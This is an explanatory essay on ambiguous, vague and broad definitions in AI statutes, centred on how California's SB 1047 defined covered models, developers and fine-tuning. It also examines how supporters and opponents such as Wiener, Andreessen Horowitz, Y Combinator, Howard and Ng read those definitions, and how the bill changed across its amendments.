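# Ambiguous Definitions in AI Statutes and How They Are Misread in Public Debate

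## What makes a legal definition ambiguous, and what SB 1047 proposed

A statutory definition is a provision, usually near the start of a law, that fixes what a word means wherever the law uses it. Legislatures write definitions because everyday words are imprecise and a few nouns often determine what a law covers. Laws on artificial intelligence rely heavily on definitions. A legislature that wants to regulate only the most powerful AI models has to describe those models in words, and that description determines who must comply. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the Legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, is a well-known example. People argued for months about whom it would bind, and part of the argument was about what its definitions meant.

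Where a law leaves a word undefined, American courts give it its ordinary meaning, a rule that the Supreme Court has long treated as an "axiom", according to *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, an article in the Virginia Law Review. A definition in the law overrides that rule, and can make a word's meaning broader or narrower than usual. Ruth Sullivan's textbook on statutory interpretation, which a contributor quotes on Law Stack Exchange, gives the example of a provision in which "fish" includes shellfish, crustaceans and marine mammals, so a whale is a fish under that provision. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, narrows "whistleblower" to someone who gives information "to the Commission", meaning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A man named Somers told senior managers at his employer, Digital Realty, about suspected violations of securities law, and later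 lost his job. He was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but he had not reported to the SEC, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) quotes the principle that "[w]hen a statute includes an explicit definition ..."

Somers's best argument was that the clause against retaliation also covered disclosures under an older law, and the older law protects people who report internally. That did not help, because the clause protected a "whistleblower" and so inherited the definition. (The Court left some room: it distinguished earlier cases in which following a definition would have clashed with the rest of the law.)

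SB 1047 had a longer chain of this kind. In the final text sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most duties on a "developer", defined as a person who trains a "covered model". The definitions of "critical harm", "fine-tuning" and "full shutdown" also used "covered model", so a reader who misunderstood that term would misunderstand nearly every duty.

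### Ambiguity, vagueness and breadth

In public argument, "ambiguous" often means little more than "I don't like how far this goes". It helps to be stricter.

A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its words allow two or more grammatical structures with different meanings. *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, which describes a restricted English that computers can parse, gives the example "The customer enters a card with a code." Either the card has a code on it, or the customer uses a code to enter the card. ACE's software always uses the second structure, so a writer who means the first has to rephrase.

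In statutes the usual culprit is a trailing modifier, a qualifying phrase that comes after a list. Suppose a café puts up a sign that reads "Free coffee for teachers, nurses and students with a library card". The brackets can go in two places:

- teachers, nurses and [students with a library card]
- [teachers, nurses and students] with a library card

A nurse without a library card drinks free on the first reading of the sign and pays on the second. Both readings are grammatical, so the wording alone can't settle which is meant. In *Lockhart v. United States*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether "involving a minor or ward" qualified only the last of three listed sexual offences or all of them, and the justices split. Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, discusses the case in *Another Syntactic-Ambiguity Cautionary Tale (As If We Really Needed One)* on Adams Drafting. He has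 little patience with the canons, the rules of thumb courts use to interpret such text, and advises drafters to learn to spot the ambiguity and keep it out.

An AI law might require a company to be able to shut down "its models, copies and fine-tuned versions under its control". If "under its control" qualifies only the last item, the company must be able to stop copies that strangers have downloaded to their own machines, which is impossible. If it qualifies all three, the company has the ordinary duty of being able to shut down what it controls. One 2024 version of SB 1047's shutdown provision raised a similar question.

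A vague phrase, unlike an ambiguous one, has only one reading, but its limits are unclear. When a host asks guests to "leave at a reasonable hour", everybody agrees that ten o'clock is fine and four in the morning is not, but people disagree about half past midnight. SB 1047 used a similarly vague phrase, "reasonable care", for the standard developers would have had to meet in preventing catastrophic harm. The bill narrowed the standard a little by telling courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so some uncertainty would have remained. In criminal law, too much vagueness is a constitutional defect. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction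 in the Criminal Law Context* describes the requirement that the line between lawful and unlawful conduct be clear enough for a person to understand the law's limits.

A broad term can be clear. "No animals on the bus" plainly covers a goldfish in a bag. SB 1047 defined "artificial intelligence" with similar breadth, as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. A spam filter arguably fits. This breadth had limited effect because nearly all the duties depended on the much narrower term "covered model". One exception was the whistleblower section, which protected employees of a covered developer who reported serious dangers from any AI model, covered or not.

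Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett treats precision as a separate requirement and finds that existing definitions of AI fail on all three counts. Many are imprecise because they explain AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed concept, and many are over-inclusive because they cover harmless things such as game-playing programs.

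The right response to a complaint about a definition depends on this distinction. A legislature can fix a syntactic ambiguity by moving a few words, without changing its policy. Narrowing a broad term changes who is regulated, which is a political decision. Vagueness is often intentional, since a legislature that can't foresee every case may prefer a flexible standard. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), a paper on machine-readable law, says that uncertainty from syntax is often inadvertent, while uncertainty in the meaning of terms is often deliberate. It also warns against treating this as a fixed rule. That seems right, because a committee that cannot agree may well leave a sentence ambiguous on purpose. Still, hardly anyone benefits from an accidental ambiguity, and *Law Smells* (2021), which catalogues bad patterns in legal drafting, lists the lawsuits needed to resolve one among its social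 costs.

### The technical words

AI statutes use terms that most readers have never needed. The most important is training computation, or "compute", which is the number of elementary arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns from data. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers with fractional parts. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The bill also defined a "computing cluster" as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum throughout. A real cluster of that size would take longer because it wouldn't sustain that speed.

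A compute threshold puts heavier duties on developers whose models take more than a fixed number of operations to train. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by academics whom the governor had asked for advice, lists the main examples as 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, and a training cost of $100 million in SB 1047. But SB 1047 required both a training cost above $100 million and more than 10^26 operations. A model that cost $150 million to train but took only 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered under the report's summary but not under the bill. Since even a careful expert report left out half of the test, newspaper readers are bound to do the same sometimes.

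Thresholds of this kind have known weaknesses, and they bear on how far anyone can be sure whether a model is covered.

- **Who counts.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares, the EU's and the American order among them, all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. SB 1047 likewise used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer".
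- **What counts.** The threshold regimes look only at training. Computation spent on running a finished model, known as inference, triggers no duty in any of them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), although spending more of it can make a model markedly more capable.
- **How long the number lasts.** The computation used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace the tenfold gap between the European and the American number amounts to about twenty months of progress.

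The 10^26 threshold is unambiguous, even though it can be hard to check and can be a poor proxy for danger.

Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has made available for public download, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats that step alone as enough for an "open release". It also notes that a company can open a closed model later but can't take back weights that other people already hold. "Open source" is a stricter label. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires the release of the essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use and change the model for any purpose, though experts still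 disagree about which components are essential. In public debate, people tend to use "open source" for both kinds of release. SB 1047's list of definitions included neither "open-weight" nor "open source". The final text mentions the open-source community as a source of one board member and of advice to regulators. To find out whether the bill covered an openly released model, a reader had to reason from the terms "covered model", "covered model derivative" and "controlled".

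Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually to suit it to some task. It is often cheap, and most people who work with open-weight models do it or use the results. SB 1047 gave the word an artificial meaning, much as a statute might define "fish" to include whales. The final text defined it as adjusting the weights of a *covered* model or a derivative of one. Retraining a small model on medical notes is fine-tuning in the ordinary sense, but it would not have met the bill's definition.

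The last pair of terms is "model" and "system". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and an architecture, the design that determines how they combine, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, ChatGPT the service is a system and the network behind it is a model. The boundary matters because some laws, most notably the EU AI Act, give model providers and system providers different duties, but it is poorly defined. Sun and colleagues searched the academic literature and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. Many of the 43 define a model only by its relation to a system.

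SB 1047 is a small example of the confusion between AI models and AI systems. Its March 2024 version defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gives the bill's name with "Systems" in the heading and "Models" in the body. The final text regulated models but did not define "model."

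### SB 1047 in outline

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. It aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI models more powerful than any known at the time. In California's terminology, Wiener was the bill's author, and its sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

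Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", meaning chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The later parts of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, added yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and whistleblower protections. They also set penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first serious violation and 30 percent for later ones.

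The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day, 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. In Schuett's terms, he was calling the bill both under-inclusive and over-inclusive, but he did not say it was unclear which models it covered.

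The bill changed repeatedly, though, and some of the changes were large. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22, besides the original and final texts. The June entries below come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a June 18 hearing.

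| Version | Which newly trained models | Which fine-tuned versions of covered models | State body |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | No separate threshold in the committee's summary | Frontier Model Division |
| June 18 (proposed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, under a new board |
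| Final, August | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Board of Frontier Models only |

In April 2024, it was correct to say that the bill might cover a company whose cheaply trained model merely matched the leading models on standard tests. By September, that was false. The March version also made developers certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury. According to Tech Policy Press, the August amendments removed that penalty and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Tech Policy Press dates these changes to August 15, when a committee approved them, but the amended text came out on August 19. Similarly, the June analysis describes wording that the Legislature did not publish until two days after the hearing. Readers therefore need to know the date of a claim about SB 1047 to judge whether it is right,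 and many apparent misreadings may be accurate readings of superseded text.

In its analysis, the committee described "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception" about the bill and tried to correct the record, in particular for open-source developers who feared a built-in kill switch. The committee was hardly neutral, having approved the bill 8 to 0. Its remark still raises the question of how much a bill's wording is to blame when people misjudge what it covers. The same question recurs in later disputes over AI laws. Better drafting would have prevented much of the dispute if the wording caused most of the errors, but very little of it if the wording was clear enough and people went wrong for other reasons.

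## Three explanations of why the bill was misread

People have offered three accounts of why so many readers got SB 1047 wrong. Supporters of the bill thought the text was clear enough and that opponents misstated it. Critics blamed the drafters and thought a cautious developer had every reason to assume the worst about an unclear sentence. In a later account, which a law student worked out for the statutes that followed SB 1047, every new law normally leaves some questions for officials and courts to answer. The accounts overlap more than the quarrel suggested. For example, Senator Wiener accused two of the bill's best-known opponents of "highly inflammatory distortions" and in the same letter asked them to send better wording.

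### Clear text, false claims

In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) complained of "misconception" about the bill and answered the fears one at a time. They wrote that the bill did not set up a state licensing scheme for AI, ban models above a given size, or impose exorbitant costs on startups that want to train large models. They added that the risk assessments it required resembled those that the big developers already claimed to carry out.

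Wiener had been answering the same fears for a month. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated May 20, Wiener (2024) called the talk of prison for training or releasing a model "baseless". His sharper July 1 letter to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), went through their statements under headings that began "False claim".

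Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published on September 27, two days before the veto, makes the fullest case for this view. It acknowledges that some opponents had a different philosophy of regulation and that the bill had had real problems. But it identifies four misrepresentations, about how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, what perjury means, which models needed a shutdown switch, and who had to comply, though it concedes that the shutdown switch question is "more ambiguous". It also says that legislators changed the bill partly to accommodate opposition that these errors had stirred up.

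Three of the claims are easy to set beside the text.

One common claim was that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and its co-signatories wrote in June that the bill "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", and to do so before training began. They were objecting to the bill's "limited duty exemption". A developer qualified for it by giving "reasonable assurance" that a planned model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Qualifying models were exempt from the bill's later requirements. By the committee staff's description, then, a developer who couldn't give the assurance only had to meet those requirements. Reasonable assurance is also less than a guarantee. A later version of the bill stated, in a sentence Brookings quotes, that the phrase "does not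 mean full certainty or practical certainty."

The letter did have a point about timing. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that a developer had to judge the model before training it but could not judge it without training it. Committee staff, who supported the bill, agreed that this was confusing and struck out the exemption. A safety plan replaced it, and the plan had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Under that wording, the developer could be less than certain and some risk could remain.

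In August the wording softened again, to "reasonable care". *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, explained this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. On August 23, when the bill's text required no guarantee, Brooks (2024) still wrote in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated bad actors had spent $10 million modifying it. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, a company known for openly released image models.

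The claim was false, but people could make it without malice. In their June analysis, the committee's own staff worried that an original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model after other people had fine-tuned it. The staff were sympathetic to the bill and had just read it line by line, yet they used the same word.

The perjury claim was based on a real clause. Until August, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator's open letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported on June 24. But a perjury conviction in California requires that a person willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false, so an engineer who tests a model honestly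 and misses a danger has not committed perjury. Wiener had said in May, before the letter came out, that "no one gets convicted of perjury for honest mistakes."

Andreessen Horowitz took a month to reply to Wiener, and its reply is more careful than the slogan. In a fourteen-page letter of August 2 signed by its chief legal officer, the firm conceded that the senator was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It objected to what executives would have to swear to, such as the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause. Because these are judgments about the future, lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable danger, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. That is a decent argument against the clause, and it differs from Y Combinator's. The firm overreached when it added that officers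 might face criminal liability for leaving out some dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", because an honest omission is not a knowing lie.

The last explanation is fear of prosecutors. Brookings reported the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company, but also noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often, because intent is hard to prove.

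The startup claim was the least clear-cut of the three. In his May letter, Wiener acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the language could burden smaller developers and academics, and the bill's text at the time still covered models that only matched the performance of the largest ones. After the Legislature added the $100 million cost test in June, Wiener could write on July 1 that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered".

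Andreessen Horowitz called this incorrect. Some of its reasons were better than others:

- Several startups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. This is true to the word "startup", which Wiener was using loosely. It doesn't show that the bill reached small companies.
- The bill also covered fine-tuning. Here the firm had caught a real omission. Under the June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer too, with no minimum cost. Wiener mentioned this elsewhere in the same letter, but the flat sentence left it out.
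- Anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because "covered model derivative" had no threshold. This is a mistake. That definition describes things, and the duties fell on a "developer", meaning a person who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A law on dog licences may define "dog" to include puppies, but the owner still needs the licence.
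- At least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that number applied to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered. The firm's three examples were models trained from scratch, which the bill covered only above 10^26.

If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, which is well beyond most small firms. The firm was worried about later years, when computing would be cheaper and a state agency could reset the fine-tuning number. The June text had no dollar floor to guard against this. The August text added a fixed floor of $10 million. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that a person who spends less than that "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill."

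The bill's text therefore refutes the guarantee claim and the jail claim, and after June it also refutes most of the startup claim. Calling these claims "misrepresentation" implies that opponents knew they were false, which the record doesn't show. Andreessen Horowitz cited section numbers for its mistaken claims, as people do when they have misread a text.

Supporters weren't always exact either. After a group of House Democrats criticized the bill, *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply on the supporters' campaign site, called some of the group's claims "outright false". One was that developers would have to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. The reply said that the bill did not require this and that NIST had released guidance in July 2024. That guidance was a draft, as Wiener (2024) acknowledged on August 11 in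 *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*.

### Careless drafting and wary readers

The best evidence that the drafting was poor comes from the bill's friends. The Assembly analysis that complained of misconception also contains a long list of faults in the text then in print:

- The definition of "developer" excluded "a computing cluster". Staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and using it only to train its next model.
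- A mere copy of a model counted as a "derivative", and derivatives were exempt from most duties. A developer could have copied a model onto other hardware and walked away from the rules.
- The bill told developers to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model. Staff looked the verb up in Merriam-Webster and concluded that it might mean only trying hard not to.
- The definition of "critical harm" simply pointed to the definition of "hazardous capability".
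- The bill ignored harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. A robot that went on a stabbing spree might have fallen outside, since its maker could have picked up a knife.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee had found another drafting error. Its staff explained in a footnote that the phrase "in 2024" should have been deleted from the definition of "covered model" in an earlier round of amendments, and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

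These faults were real, and the June amendments fixed several of them. But most of them worked in developers' favor. A literal reader would have thought the bill too weak, whereas the public complaint was that it was too harsh. The dispute about territory followed the same pattern. Y Combinator said companies outside California would not be subject to the bill, Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, and Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such words. The firm seems to have been right about the wording, since neither the definition of "developer" proposed in June nor the final one mentions place. Such a gap gives a company a possible way to avoid the bill, but it gives a hobbyist no reason to fear it.

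Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, wrote two essays about SB 1047 in June 2024. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) starts its argument about wording from the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

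1. Training first produces a base model, which predicts missing words. Its weights are a list of numbers, and running it turns one list of numbers into another. By itself it influences nothing.
2. A base model therefore doesn't meet the definition.
3. More than 99 percent of the computation usually goes into the base model. The fine-tuned versions that people actually use add very little of their own, so they fall below the threshold.
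4. The bill thus covers almost no large models.

Howard also thought a legislator could not solve this by reading the definition broadly. Developers would then have to show that a base model was safe before releasing it, which would be impossible for an open model because anyone who downloads it can cheaply retrain it to do something else. In his view, the bill would therefore end open release at the frontier under the broad reading and have no effect under the narrow one.

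Two days later, Howard (2024) reported in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* that, according to committee staff, the definition came from AB 2885, a bill meant to give California law one definition of artificial intelligence. The bill's drafters had combined definitions from the United States and abroad, all of which described a system. SB 1047 had attached the result to the word "model". Wiener's July letter fits this account, since it defends the definition as harmonized with the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system.

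Howard's history is convincing, but his conclusion that the bill covered almost nothing is less so. The definition requires only outputs that *can* influence an environment, and a base model running on a laptop meets that requirement by putting text on a screen. Howard himself allowed that a "very broad and creative interpretation" would bring base models in, but that reading takes little creativity, because the bill was about models trained with 10^26 operations. By August the drafters had moved the definition to "artificial intelligence" and left "model" undefined. That removed the wording his argument relied on but did not settle whether a set of weights alone counts.

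Howard also complained that the bill used "deploy" and "release" without defining either. For him, releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, and deploying it means running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A company can therefore deploy a model without releasing it. Howard wanted the law to regulate only deployment. The distinction is useful, and the bill should probably have drawn it. But the main duties in the June and final texts apply to "using" a model or "making it available" for commercial or public use, which together cover both activities. Defining the terms would have made this easier to see, but exempting release, as Howard wanted, would have required a change of policy.

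Other critics objected to vague words more than to misplaced ones. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, called the bill "vague, ambiguous" in a newsletter written after the June amendments. Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, pointed to the duty to take protections "appropriate in light of the risks" when leading researchers disagree about what the risks are. Ng said a highly placed lawyer in the California government had found the text hard to understand too. (Ng's own summary has a trailing-modifier problem. The bill, he wrote, put reporting requirements on any developers that "fine-tune models or develop models that cost more than $100 million" in training. Does the price tag apply to fine-tuning? A reader who thinks it doesn't will conclude that the bill covers everyone who fine-tunes anything.)

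Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined, and that the bill explained "reasonable assurance" only by what it was not. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, made the same complaint about "reasonable assurance" in an August 8 joint letter with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They asked the Legislature to work with open-source developers, academics and businesses to define the phrase.

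Vagueness can lead a reader to assume the worst because the developer acts now and somebody else interprets the law later. Ng imagined a team that releases a model after taking safeguards it honestly thinks are reasonable. A few years later, opinion about AI has shifted, and an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were not reasonable. Brooks similarly argued that a jury would decide what the standards meant "only at trial". Under the final text, a first serious violation could have cost the developer of a $100 million model up to $10 million. A company that plans for the harshest plausible reading under those conditions is being prudent, though it may sound alarmist when it explains its plans in public.

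Wiener replied in the May letter that developers were already subject to an "extremely broad and vague standard", the California Civil Code's requirement that everyone take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. SB 1047 at least added specifics. Andreessen Horowitz responded that existing liability is narrower than Wiener claimed, because contracts with users often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That is true, but people killed or injured in a catastrophe would mostly have no contract with the developer, and the claims would not be for purely financial loss. Wiener had the stronger argument on reasonable care. But "reasonable assurance" had no comparable body of court decisions behind it, and the Legislature eventually dropped it.

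### Wording or policy?

Complaints about a bill's wording often come with complaints about its policy. Asking whether an objection would remain if the bill were perfectly drafted separates the two fairly well.

| Objection | Who raised it | Could redrafting alone meet it? | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model" has a definition written for systems | Howard | Yes | Defined "artificial intelligence" and left "model" undefined |
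| "Reasonable assurance" has only a negative definition | Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla | Partly | Switched to "reasonable care" and listed factors |
| The definition of an open-source model leaves out models released with some restrictions | Mozilla | Yes | Dropped the definition |
| Fine-tuning has no minimum cost | Andreessen Horowitz | No, it changes who must comply | Added a $10 million floor |
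| A state agency can move the thresholds | Andreessen Horowitz, Ng, Mozilla | No | Let the agency change operation counts but not dollar amounts |
| Developers answer for what strangers do with a model | Mozilla, Brooks | No | Kept the duty, but only for harm the developer caused or materially enabled |
| The law should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone | Ng, Howard | No | Made no change |

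The policy objections were more serious. One concerned who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. The June text left the original developer responsible until somebody else had retrained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which committee staff doubted was workable. According to leaked and perhaps unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). OpenAI said that behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training data. Rewording the bill could not enable a developer to foresee every such change, so legislators had to decide who should carry the risk.

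Some opponents hardly mentioned the wording. Lofgren (2024), a member of Congress from California and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. As Wiener quotes the letter in his reply, she faulted the bill for "addressing hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Even an objection to which models a bill covers can be about policy rather than wording. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, attributed the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered, and Newsom's concern was that it covered the wrong ones.

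A harsher charge combined the two kinds of complaint. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, reported on August 13 that critics found the language "strategically ambiguous", which implies that the ambiguity was deliberate. But between May and August Wiener narrowed the bill's coverage, dropped the perjury clause, replaced an unfamiliar standard with a familiar one, and kept asking opponents for suggested wording. He would have had little reason to do any of this if he had wanted to keep the bill's reach uncertain.

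### Leaving it to officials and courts

By late 2025 California had enacted several narrower AI laws, and the argument about unclear terms had shifted to them. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, published in Lawfare on December 9, Justin Curl (2025), then a law student at Harvard and an adviser to New Mexico's attorney general, assumes that statutes are unfinished when enacted. He asks who should define the open terms, and when. He does not treat those terms as a scandal or as proof that someone misread the laws.

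By default, companies guess at what compliance means, prosecutors and private plaintiffs sue, courts disagree with one another, and "something resembling clarity" emerges only after some years. Curl would rather have state officials resolve the main doubts before each law takes effect. He examined four terms, three of which show what guidance could do. The fourth is "frontier model" in SB 53, the 2025 law on catastrophic risk. He thought the definition left the treatment of fine-tuned open models unclear.

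SB 243 requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit material in conversations with minors. Judges often decide what is reasonable by looking at what the rest of an industry does, so a company gains little by exceeding common practice. Curl wants the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which oversees the law, to publish acceptable error rates. It should also tell companies to accept some wrongly blocked requests in exchange for fewer harmful replies.

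AB 853 requires large platforms to label AI-generated content "to the extent technically feasible". A screenshot can remove a watermark, so a platform could argue that detecting AI-generated content in screenshots is not feasible. The law also does not set a date for judging feasibility. Curl proposes a periodic review that would give platforms about 12 to 18 months to adopt a better method once one exists.

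AB 621, on sexual deepfakes, comes closest to having a sentence with two readings. It requires written consent in a particular form. A strict reader would conclude that there is no consent without the form, while a more flexible reader would treat the missing form as one piece of evidence about what the creator knew. Curl thinks the attorney general should announce when he would prosecute, whichever reading is correct. An advantage of this approach is that companies could rely on a published enforcement policy without waiting for a court to interpret the sentence. But the policy wouldn't bind private parties, who can also sue under AB 621, as Curl's table of the laws shows. Guidance would have gone further under SB 1047, since only the attorney general could have sued under it.

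The June version of SB 1047 would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and draft model jury instructions, which addressed Ng's fear of unpredictable juries. Critics objected that the Division was unelected and too powerful. The August amendments removed it from the bill and, by Calvin's account, passed on its three most important tasks: adjusting the computation threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Drafting jury instructions was not among them. Critics' demands for a smaller bureaucracy and a clearer law partly conflicted.

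In his August letter to Lofgren, Wiener argued for legislating despite unclear standards, writing that if the Legislature waits until standards are completely clear, it will "never enact any legislation at all." Andreessen Horowitz had already granted that courts and agencies can clarify a statute, but argued that the uncertainty would discourage developers in the short term, when AI development mattered most. The firm was also wary of guidance itself because courts and regulators tend to treat voluntary guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, though Curl would probably consider that a benefit.

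This account explains vagueness well but the events of 2024 less well. The bill had not become law, so no agency could issue guidance on it and no court could interpret it. The nearest substitutes were committee analyses and letters from the bill's author, and people kept making the disputed claims whether or not they had read these documents.

### Where the accounts part

Each explanation may be right about some sentences and wrong about others, so the dispute is easier to settle one sentence at a time. The three camps disagree on four questions.

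Ambiguity can explain a misreading only where the text had more than one reading. Where it had only one, the critics' mistakes need another explanation. "Reasonable assurance" had one meaning, though its boundary was vague. After June, the definition of "developer" also had one meaning, which Andreessen Horowitz missed. The shutdown clause is the strongest candidate for real ambiguity, and Brookings partly conceded that it was ambiguous.

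If the bill had two possible readings, the risk to developers depended on which one a court would have chosen. According to Andreessen Horowitz, California courts start with the ordinary meaning, then turn to aids such as context, purpose and legislative history. Developers' wariness was sensible if judges could easily have chosen the broader reading, but if these steps reliably lead to the narrow one, the danger was remote.

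Ordinary readers, such as founders and open-source volunteers, don't read with the canons of statutory interpretation in mind, and most of them learned about the bill from a newsletter or a post. A sentence that a court would interpret correctly can still mislead almost everyone else who reads it. When that happens, someone who makes a false statement about the bill may be honestly reporting what the words seemed to mean.

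The supporters' account predicts that clearer wording would have changed little of what people said. Brooks's use of "guarantee" supports this, because it came after the Legislature had adopted the softer standard. The critics' account predicts that false claims about a sentence stop once the sentence is corrected. The perjury clause offers the clearest test because it was removed in August, though its removal took away what people objected to as well as the wording they misread.

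## Were SB 1047's definitions really ambiguous?

Whether SB 1047's definitions were ambiguous depends on which of the bill's twelve versions a critic was reading. The last is the enrolled bill that went to the governor, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to September 3. Some disputed passages were syntactically ambiguous, so the same words could cover a model or leave it out. Others had one meaning that was broader than people liked, or contained a plain mistake.

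### "In 2024" and "similar performance"

Wiener's original text covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered a model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. "In 2024" can go with several parts of that sentence:

- If it goes with "trained", the definition covers models that developers trained during 2024. A model from 2025 is outside it, however large.
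- If it goes with "operations", only work done in 2024 counts. A training run that does 8 × 10^25 operations before New Year and 4 × 10^25 afterwards stays under the line, although it does 1.2 × 10^26 in all.
- If it goes with the number, 10^26 is merely the threshold for 2024, and another figure might apply later.

The first reading is the most natural grammatically but makes the least sense as policy. California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, and developers would have had to meet many of the bill's duties before training began. A law limited to models trained in 2024 would therefore have covered almost nothing.

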